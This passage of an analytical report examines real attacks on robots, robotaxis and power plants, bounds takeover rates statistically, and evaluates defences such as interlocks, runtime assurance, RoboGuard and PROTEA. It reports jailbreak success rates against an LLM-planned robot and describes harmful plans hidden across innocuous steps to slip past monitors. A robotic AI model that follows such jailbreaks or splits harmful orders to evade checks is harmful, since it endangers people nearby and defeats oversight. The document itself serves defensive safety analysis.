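| Ecovacs robot vacuums, three US homes | May 2024 | Takeover of movement, with surveillance | Yes |
| Fifty robotaxis summoned to one street, San Francisco | July 2025 | Disruption | Yes |
| Robot vacuums, Russia | February 2026 | Theft of data | Unconfirmed |
| DJI robot vacuums, about 7,000 homes | February 2026 | Accidental access to video | No |
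| Yarbo robot lawnmowers | May 2026 | Demonstration | No |
| Robotaxis trapped and egged, Denver | From September 2026 | Disruption | Yes |

### Robotaxis stopped from the street

People can stop a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, which a human driver would get out and remove. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) describes a campaign by the activist group Safe Street Rebel against the two companies. According to *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* (Cuthbertson), the car treats the cone as a construction hazard that it can't pass.

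A man in Denver reportedly blocks Waymo's cars with his own Toyota Corolla, surrounds them with cones and throws eggs at them. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, cites a police report that attributes at least 30 eggings to him since Waymo began offering rides there in September. Waymo sought charges in seven cases, but the district attorney considered it a civil matter. The company says cleaning costs $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would be $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 cars. He disrupts the service by trapping the cars. The eggs alone would be ordinary vandalism, like the firework a San Francisco crowd threw into an empty Waymo in 2024.

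People can also stop a robotaxi without any equipment because, to protect pedestrians, it won't drive off while somebody is standing close to it. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a man who punched a Waymo's windows and threatened to kill the three passengers. Waymo's support staff said they wouldn't direct the car away with a person nearby, and the passengers couldn't take over the driving. A taxi driver could have driven off much sooner, but this attack lasted about six minutes, until the man moved far enough away for the car to leave.

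In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz arranged for 50 people to order Waymos to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at the same time. He called it the first "Waymo DDOS" (The Independent, *Road to nowhere*, 2025), after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a server with requests. According to Carscoops, the cars left after about ten minutes and each no-show cost $5, which would come to $250 for 50 cars. Waymo disabled rides until the next morning (Hong, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, 2026). The prank kept other customers from getting a ride.

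This stunt depended less on the cars' AI than the cones did. Fifty human taxi drivers might also have turned up, since each would have known only about their own passenger.

### Household robots under a stranger's control

The clearest cases of attackers taking control of a machine's movement involve robot vacuum cleaners. In May 2024, attackers hijacked Ecovacs Deebot X2 robots in at least three American homes. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer, saw in the Ecovacs app that a stranger was using his robot's camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot, but it soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse in front of his son. On the same day, somebody used a robot in Los Angeles to chase its owner's dog. Five days later, somebody shouted slurs through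 one in El Paso until its owner unplugged it.

Ecovacs told Swenson that the likely cause was credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords stolen from one website on another. A four-digit PIN was also meant to protect the camera and the remote control. But two security researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, not the robot or the server, so an attacker who bypassed the app could bypass the PIN too. Ecovacs says it has fixed this, but Dennis Giese, one of the researchers, says the fix was insufficient. Nobody has established which weaknesses the attackers used or how many robots they reached.

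The vacuums choose their own routes, but the attackers didn't need to deceive the navigation software because they could use the remote control. In the robotaxi cases, nobody broke into anything. The people with the cones relied on the car's own decision to stop and couldn't make it go anywhere.

The reports from Russia are weaker evidence. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Smart Vacuum Cleaners to Access Home Networks and Personal Data*, an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, describes hackers actively using vacuum cleaners to collect images, sound and other personal data. It lists five articles, all from 20 February 2026, but no victims. The articles seem to be based on one expert's account, that of Sergei Zolotukhin of the security company F6. Kim, writing for Logos Press, reports his account more cautiously, saying that attackers usually break into the Wi-Fi router first, may then hack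 the vacuum cleaner, and could use its camera and microphone. The technique is plausible, but it can't be counted as an attack until somebody identifies a case.

Another case involved unauthorised access but no attack. Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026) describes a hobbyist in Spain who wanted to steer his DJI Romo with a video game controller. He used an AI tool to hack the vacuum and unintentionally gained access to thousands of other people's robots. The owners hadn't agreed to this, but he wasn't trying to harm or watch anyone. DJI has reportedly fixed the problem.

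Andreas Makris, who helped disclose the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, has shown that robot lawnmowers, which have blades, can be taken over too. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) says he controlled Yarbo mowers from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of the technology site The Verge in the United States.

### No confirmed takeover of a driverless vehicle

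Two news searches and one general web search, covering reports up to early December 2026, found no confirmed case of an attacker taking control of a driverless vehicle's movement. They didn't include a case-by-case check of the incident databases, so they could have missed a case that got little coverage.

Warnings about such a takeover also lack a real example of one. Thorvaldsen (2026), in *Robotaxis are coming to London*, fears that a hacker could take over a whole fleet and cause chaos in a city. He mentions a flaw in Kia's web portal that let outsiders track cars, unlock them and start their engines, and a flaw in fleet management software that let outsiders turn an engine off. Neither flaw involved a robotaxi. Thorvaldsen also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he runs Qbee, which sells software for managing connected devices.

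The National's *Driverless vehicles are now in hackers' crosshairs* (2025) reports that David Colombo, then 19, told officials in Dubai how he had hacked 25 Teslas in 13 countries. The article doesn't describe any harm to the owners. Colombo was urging governments to work with companies on security. The article also quotes Waymo as saying it has a "robust process" for dealing with threats, but Waymo gives few details that an outsider could check.

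### Power systems without an AI agent

Attackers have caused much larger physical effects where there was no AI agent to deceive. On 23 December 2015, they cut power to more than 225,000 customers in Ukraine. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial security team, reports that they used legitimate logins to open circuit breakers remotely. The attack affected three power companies, according to E-ISAC and SANS. The US government later attributed it to the Russian state, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

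On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a national incident response team, describes ordinary weaknesses at the farms, where remote-access devices didn't require a second proof of identity and many controllers still had their default passwords. The attackers damaged the controllers' software and grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data.

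CERT Polska believes the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms. Even losing all 30 wouldn't have destabilised the national grid at the time.

Another attack that month did stop machinery. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the attackers also got into a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. They shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system, interrupting the combined production of heat and electricity. The operators reacted quickly and customers kept their heating. The attackers got in through a private APN, a closed section of a mobile phone network that an organisation reserves for its own devices. A configuration mistake let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route, but found that many Polish organisations had the same configuration.

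The official accounts don't mention an AI agent at any of these sites. The attacks did not require one, because people could already operate the breakers and the turbine through a network. If an owner installs an agent in such a plant, these older routes of attack therefore remain unless somebody closes them.

### What zero takeovers in 271 million miles can show

If nobody has hijacked a driverless car, the distance these cars have travelled puts a limit on how common hijackings can be. Suppose takeovers happen at random, independently of each other, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e⁻ʳⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

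e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Assuming that none of those miles included a takeover, the bound is

3 ÷ 271.3 million = 1.1 takeovers per 100 million miles

or one every 90 million miles. Stumpf gives Waymo's current pace as about 4 million miles a week, so the fleet covers 90 million miles in about 23 weeks. Even on these favourable assumptions, the record can't rule out two takeovers a year.

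That is still low compared with other dangers on the road. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 60 times the upper bound for takeovers. If takeovers happen at random, a passenger who cares only about the average risk of a journey should worry more about ordinary crashes.

The miles also have to be comparable. Waymo drove its miles in five areas, mainly Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They provide little evidence about another company's cars with different software, and none about warehouse robots.

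### Attackers who choose their moment

The rule of three works badly for attacks because people decide when to carry them out, whereas the risk of something like a tyre puncture is small and roughly the same for each mile. Before September 2026, Waymo had no customers in Denver and therefore no record of anyone trapping its cars there. One man then trapped them at least 30 times in about three months. Those incidents weren't independent, and the rate could fall to zero if he moved away or rise if others copied him.

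A capable attacker may also spend a long time preparing. In Ukraine, the attackers studied the power companies' networks for about six months, then hit the companies within 30 minutes of one another, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. In Poland, they changed settings on at least one computer on 8 December and probed other equipment on the 25th, but did no damage until the 29th. Neither intrusion would have shown up in a count of outages or damaged controllers during the preparations.

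The attackers hit all 30 Polish farms in one day. Suppose each farm had previously run for ten years without an attack. The rule of three would have put the upper bound on the attack rate at 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent per farm per year. That is at most about one attack every three years across all 30 farms.

The risk of an attack on a whole fleet should also be measured per year rather than per mile. If an intruder can control every car by breaking into one server, the relevant evidence is how long that server has gone without a break-in. Suppose it has gone five years. The upper bound is then 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 break-ins a year, or a chance of up to about 45 per cent of at least one break-in in the coming year. That record is reassuring, but it can't show that the yearly risk is small.

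Attackers' motives and abilities also change. A blackmailer or hostile state has much less to gain from attacking a fleet of 100 cars than one of 10,000, and may wait for the fleet to grow. Waymo's cars drove all 271.3 million miles before AISI reported that AI models could take over a hardened company network by themselves.

### Missing cases, double counting and unknown totals

Swenson noticed the attack on his vacuum cleaner because the attacker shouted at him. An attacker who only wanted to watch could have stayed silent, and ABC News reports that attackers could disable the warning sound that was supposed to play when the camera was in use. Attacks in which the attacker is easy to notice are therefore overrepresented among recorded cases.

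Even when investigators know about an attack, the public may not hear of it for months. CERT Polska disclosed the shutdown of the smaller plant's turbine more than seven months after it happened. Readers of the January report would have thought the campaign had caused no loss of generation.

Waymo's safety data would also miss a hijacked car that drove to the wrong place without hitting anything, because they come from crashes that the company has to report under a federal order. The data include about 180 crashes with a reported injury, at a rate of 0.67 per million miles. If a hijacked car did hit something, the crash might look like any other, because the categories describe what the car hit or how, and none covers interference by an attacker.

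Under-reporting weakens the rule of three directly. If only one takeover in five became public, then an empty public record would give

3 ÷ (0.2 × 271.3 million) = 5.5 takeovers per 100 million miles

which is one every four or five weeks at Waymo's current pace. Nobody knows the real share. A crash in a busy street would be hard to hide, but a company might quietly deal with an intruder who moved one empty car across a depot.

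Incident databases can also make attacks look more common than they are. The AI Incident Database links the ABC News article to 16 reports about a single incident, so counting reports would count that incident 16 times. The OECD's monitor works from news articles and uses an AI system to explain why each event qualifies. OECD's *Robot Vacuum AI Security Flaw Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), which seems to describe the hobbyist's accidental discovery, classifies it as an incident with realised harm. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) is dated January 2025 but apparently concerns one of the Ecovacs cases from the previous May. A chart of attacks over time based on these entries would therefore partly reflect the timing of news coverage.

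Companies that count incidents usually have an interest in the result, as Upstream Security does with its broad count of attacks on vehicle "assets". In Griffith's article, Waymo called the attack on the three passengers a "rare occurrence" but gave no rate. Ecovacs said it had found no evidence that its own systems were breached, a statement that put the blame on customers' passwords. These claims may be true, but outsiders can't check them without the definitions and the underlying cases.

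For most robots, we don't know how many machines were in use or for how many hours, so we can't turn the number of attacks into a rate. Three hijacked vacuum cleaners would be one in 1,000 if 3,000 were in use, but one in a million if 3 million were, and the three include only cases that owners reported. When a fleet is small, a year without a takeover doesn't rule out a rate that would cause many takeovers in a larger fleet. If 1,000 delivery robots work for a year without a takeover, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3 per cent per robot per year. Among a million robots, that rate would mean 3,000 takeovers a year.

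## Can design keep a compromised agent from causing physical harm?

When attackers shut down a turbine at a Polish heating plant, customers kept their heating because the operators reacted quickly. A harmful order from a deceived or hacked AI agent may also do no damage if something stops it before it reaches the machinery. The last premise of the case against agents is that nothing stops such an order.

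Suppose an agent at a town's waterworks runs the pump that fills a storage tank. The agent reads the water level, electricity prices and work orders, and fills the tank when power is cheap. The tank is 4 metres high, and the water stands at 3.4 metres. An attacker plants a false work order, and the agent sets the pump to run at full speed for eight hours. The water rises 2 centimetres a minute, so the tank will overflow after 30 minutes and flood the pump room. All numbers about this waterworks, here and below, are invented.

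### Five barriers between the order and the pump

The waterworks can limit the agent's permissions. If the agent's account can only start the pump, stop it and set its speed, a deceived agent can't switch off an alarm or rewrite the controller's program. Unitree's robot dog lacked this protection, since its language model could turn off obstacle avoidance. But these limits don't stop the agent from following the false order, because running the pump is its job.

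*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, recommends that a plant send its data out to the AI system. The system then needs no standing access to the plant's network, so the agent can advise the operator but can't start a pump.

A separate program can check the agent's plan before the pump starts. Running the pump for eight hours at 2 centimetres a minute would add 9.6 metres of water to a 4-metre tank, so the program would reject the plan. It would miss any danger its rules don't cover, and it needs correct information about the tank.

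A simple controller with a fixed limit could switch off the pump at 3.8 metres, whatever the agent orders. That would end this attack after 20 minutes. The controller fails if the level sensor reads too low or if the attacker can change the limit.

A hardware interlock does the same job without software. A float rises with the water and opens a switch in the pump's power supply, and no message over the network can close it again. But a float can jam, and maintenance staff may bypass it and forget to restore it. It also protects only against overfilling, so it doesn't help if an attacker stops the pump and lets the tank run dry.

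Designers could also require an operator to approve the agent's orders. She may notice that an order makes no sense even if it breaks no rule. But if she gets 200 requests a day, that is 73,000 a year, of which perhaps one is harmful. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours a day, and she would probably start approving them without looking. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand.

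### Barriers that fail together

Five barriers offer much less protection than their number suggests if one false reading or one break-in defeats several of them:

| Barrier | If the level sensor reads too low | If the attacker controls the plant's network |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Unaffected, but they don't stop this order | Fail if he can change the agent's rights |
| Plan check | Fails | Fails if he can alter or bypass the program |
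| Controller with a fixed limit | Fails | Fails if he can change the limit remotely |
| Float interlock | Works | Works |
| Human approval | Fails unless the operator looks at the tank | Fails if he can falsify her screen or her answer |

Suppose the plan check, the controller and the operator each miss one harmful order in ten, independently of each other. All three then miss the same order one time in 1,000. Now suppose the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of falsifying the sensor that all three rely on, and that they all fail when he does. The chance that the order gets past them is

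0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1 per cent

which is 51 times as high. A fourth barrier that used the same sensor would barely change this figure. A float that fails one time in 100, for reasons unrelated to the sensor, would reduce it to about 1 in 2,000.

If the attacker can't reach both sensors, a second one helps for the same reason that sensor fusion helps in a car. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what they can see and hear.

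### When a simpler controller takes over

Runtime assurance is a more flexible version of the fixed limit. An AI agent, which nobody can fully verify, runs the machine most of the time. A monitor tracks the machine's condition, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the machine nears a limit.

The monitor needs an exact definition of "near". Engineers call a condition recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits from there. At each check, the monitor works out every condition the machine could reach before the next check, whatever the agent orders. The agent stays in control only if all of them are recoverable:

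*R*(*x*) ⊆ *S*

Here *x* is the machine's current condition, *R*(*x*) is the set of conditions it could reach before the next check, and *S* is the set of recoverable conditions. If any condition in *R*(*x*) lies outside *S*, the simple controller takes over immediately, because the machine might be unrecoverable by the next check.

For the tank, suppose the monitor checks the level once a minute, the pump takes two minutes to stop, and the sensor may be wrong by 10 centimetres. The water could rise by another 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 centimetres, so the simple controller has to take over at

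4.00 − 0.06 − 0.10 = 3.84 metres

For the pallet truck, the limit is the distance to an obstacle. If the truck's top speed is *v*, the brakes act after a delay *t* and slow it at a rate *a*, and its position may be wrong by *m*, the simple controller has to take over at a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

At 2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking of 1 metre per second squared and a position error of 0.1 metres, the truck needs 0.4 + 2 + 0.1 = 2.5 metres of room. The same truck travelled 10 metres in the five seconds the remote supervisor took to press the stop button. The formula assumes the obstacle stays still, so the truck needs more room if a person is walking towards it.

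Runtime assurance works whether the agent has been hacked or has made a mistake, because the switching condition doesn't depend on why the agent gave an order. But a monitor that receives false measurements can't protect the machine. The simple controller also needs something safe to do, and a drone above a crowd can't simply stop as a pump can.

Feng and colleagues recommend runtime assurance together with hardware safeguards suited to the machine and its risks. They propose evaluating these protections by measuring how often the machine stays within its safety constraints and how quickly its interlocks respond. They would also introduce faults on purpose and measure how often the machine recovers by itself and how long recovery takes.

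### Harm within the limits

A car stopped on a level crossing is within every limit on speed, steering and distance from other vehicles, but a train could hit it. Several of the attacks described earlier only make a car stop, and the harm they do depends on where it stops.

Runtime assurance can even cause this failure. If the simple controller can only brake, and it takes over while the car is crossing the rails, it will stop the car there. The designers should have counted a stop on the rails as a failure and given the controller another manoeuvre, such as driving on to the far side. They could also keep the car from entering the crossing unless there is room beyond it. But the car then has to locate the crossing, and an attacker may be able to falsify its map or deceive its camera. The designers also have to anticipate level crossings and every other place where stopping is dangerous.

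The waterworks has a similar problem. If its limits allow any tank level between 0.5 and 3.84 metres, a compromised agent can keep the tank at 0.6 metres without breaking them. The town would then have almost no water in reserve for a fire. Raising the lower limit to 2 metres would prevent this, but the agent would have less freedom to delay pumping until electricity is cheap.

### RoboGuard

A plan check can account for more of the situation than a fixed limit can. In RoboGuard, built by Ravichandran and colleagues, a language model uses the robot's current map to turn a few general rules, such as not harming anyone, into specific prohibitions, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak can't reach it directly.

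A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the prohibitions and replaces the plan if it breaks one. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the program always returns a plan that respects the prohibitions it receives. RoboGuard therefore fails when the language model writes the wrong prohibitions, for example because it doesn't recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

The team tested RoboGuard in simulation on the Jackal, again with a GPT-4o planner. They tried 70 harmful requests (ten wordings for each of seven behaviours) in each of three kinds of environment, for 210 attempts per attack. Some attackers used RoboPAIR, the program that automates the search for jailbreaks, and adapted their requests to RoboGuard's responses.

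| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unprotected robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapting to RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the robot's map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the prohibitions | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

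The low rates against adapting attackers are the most important result, because many defences work only against attacks their designers know about. But the attackers had only five rounds to improve each request. If each attempt had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 with it. The result with RoboGuard is consistent with a true success rate of up to 8 per cent. The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard running, but ten tasks are too few to show that it rarely refuses harmless requests, because the true refusal rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

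Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard uses one query of about 4,300 tokens per check, but they don't report the delay in seconds. A robot can wait a few seconds before it starts a plan, but not before each steering movement. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one physical test, it prohibited the robot from driving at a person only after the robot had found that person, so an attacker who hides someone from the robot's sensors also prevents that prohibition.

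### PROTEA

A plan can be harmful even if none of its steps looks dangerous. For example, a compromised kitchen robot might pour detergent into a glass, tidy up, and later empty the glass into the coffee maker. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can recognise such plans.

PROTEA first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the room. A language model then judges the plan one step at a time. If it accepts a step, a second query updates the description, for example to record that a glass now contains detergent. The baseline for comparison showed the model the whole plan and the full description.

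Harmful versions of 750 harmless household plans were made by inserting 91 behaviours, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. In the easiest versions the harmful steps came one after another, while in the hardest at least five harmless steps separated them.

Three models without strong step-by-step reasoning did badly when they judged whole plans. Llama 3.3 caught 78.7 per cent of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53.2 per cent and Phi-4 50.7 per cent. PROTEA improved all three substantially. But it made three other models worse, mainly because they raised more false alarms. Altaweel and colleagues report precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct, and we can use it to calculate the number of false alarms for every 100 harmful plans in the test:

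| Model | Caught, whole plan | False alarms, whole plan | Caught, PROTEA | False alarms, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0 | 10.2 | 92.4 | 22.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5 | 3.3 | 85.6 | 27.9 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5 | 7.3 | 94.6 | 42.7 |

When shown one step at a time, these models labeled too many steps as malicious, including switching a light on again and throwing away clean towels, which were only unnecessary or wasteful.

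False alarms matter more in a home than in this test, because nearly all real plans are harmless. If a check wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless plans, and one plan in 10,000 is harmful, it raises about 500 false alarms for every harmful plan. CISA advises operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often real problems occur.

The attackers in this test didn't adapt to PROTEA, so the test provides weaker evidence about a determined attacker than RoboGuard's does. Altaweel and colleagues don't report how much delay PROTEA adds. A harmless plan of 20 steps takes 40 queries, which would take 40 seconds at one second each. The team used a real robot only to show that it could carry out a harmful plan, throwing away a box containing medicine.

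Both defences check readable plans, so neither applies directly to a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at both judging plans and writing attacks.

### What the law requires of carmakers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets binding cybersecurity rules for manufacturers of cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. Many countries apply it under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approval. The United States isn't a party to that agreement, so the regulation doesn't govern Waymo's robotaxis there. It also doesn't cover warehouse robots or waterworks.

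To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management certificate, which is valid for up to three years. It must also assess the risks to the vehicle, including those from suppliers and outside systems, and take proportionate measures against them. The threats it must consider include employees who misuse the servers connected to its vehicles and attacks that disable those servers.

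The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't assessed the risks, protected the vehicle against them or tested the protections properly. After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles for attacks and report at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the management certificate if the reports or the manufacturer's response is inadequate.

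The need for approval gives manufacturers a strong reason to find and fix weaknesses, but approval doesn't prove that a compromised driving model can't cause a crash. The authority tests only a sample of the measures and concentrates on risks that the manufacturer itself rates as high.

The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to organise this work, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021) says it covers a vehicle's electronics from first concept to decommissioning. The standard isn't law, and UNECE mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's experts should know. According to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), it sets requirements for processes but doesn't prescribe particular technologies. A carmaker can therefore follow it without using runtime assurance or a hardware interlock.

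Both documents are changing. Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (December 2025) reported that work on a second edition was under way. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes two companion documents planned for early 2026. One defines assurance levels, so that manufacturers can match the rigour of their security work to the risk, and the other covers testing.

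GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that a UN working party adopted a clarification of the regulation's scope in September 2026, with a final vote due in March 2027. The working party also adopted guidance on vehicles that another company modifies after manufacture. Under the July proposal, which the working party revised before adopting, such a vehicle would need a new approval unless the manufacturer could show that the original one was still valid. This could affect companies that add self-driving equipment to finished cars.

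### Advice for plants

CISA and its partners state that their guidance is voluntary, although an operator may have binding duties under other laws. The guidance deals directly with AI in operational technology. In it, they warn that adding AI can create new attack surfaces, especially if it opens a route from the internet.

It advises operators to keep a person involved where AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It also advises them to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to ask suppliers for a way to turn AI features off. It says AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. In the waterworks, a language model could propose when to fill the tank, but it shouldn't replace the float or decide whether to ignore it.

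### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

An owner could object that these barriers remove the reason for buying an agent. If an operator has to approve 200 orders a day, the agent saves her little work. Narrow limits also prevent some useful actions, as the tank's higher minimum level did. Frequent false alarms from a plan check would make a household robot too annoying to use.

Some agents can be useful without controlling anything. CISA gives the fictional example of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with a target of 25 per cent less downtime. The main risk CISA lists is that staff replace a part too early.

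For agents that do control machinery, the owner can grade their authority by the consequences of each order:

| Order | Worst likely result | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a pumping schedule | Wasted time | No approval |
| Change the pump speed while the level stays between 2 and 3.5 metres | A higher electricity bill | Automatic limits |
| Let the level fall below 2 metres | Too little water for a fire | The operator's approval |
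| Change the limits or bypass the float | A flood that nothing stops | The agent has no access |

If 190 of the 200 daily orders only change the pump speed within the middle range, the operator has ten left to review. They take her 20 minutes instead of nearly seven hours, and she can look at each one properly.

A program outside the agent has to assign the grades, because an attacker who can deceive the agent could also persuade it that an order is harmless. That program needs a reliable level reading, since the same pump speed is harmless at 2.5 metres and dangerous at 3.9. It should also limit the total effect of many small orders. Otherwise an attacker could split one harmful order into 50 that look harmless, like the scattered steps in the kitchen robot's plan.

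Grading works less well when the most dangerous decisions are also the most urgent. The operator at the waterworks has 30 minutes to answer before the tank overflows, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second and can't wait for approval before it brakes for a child. No fixed grade suits braking either, because it may save a life on one street and cause a collision on a motorway.
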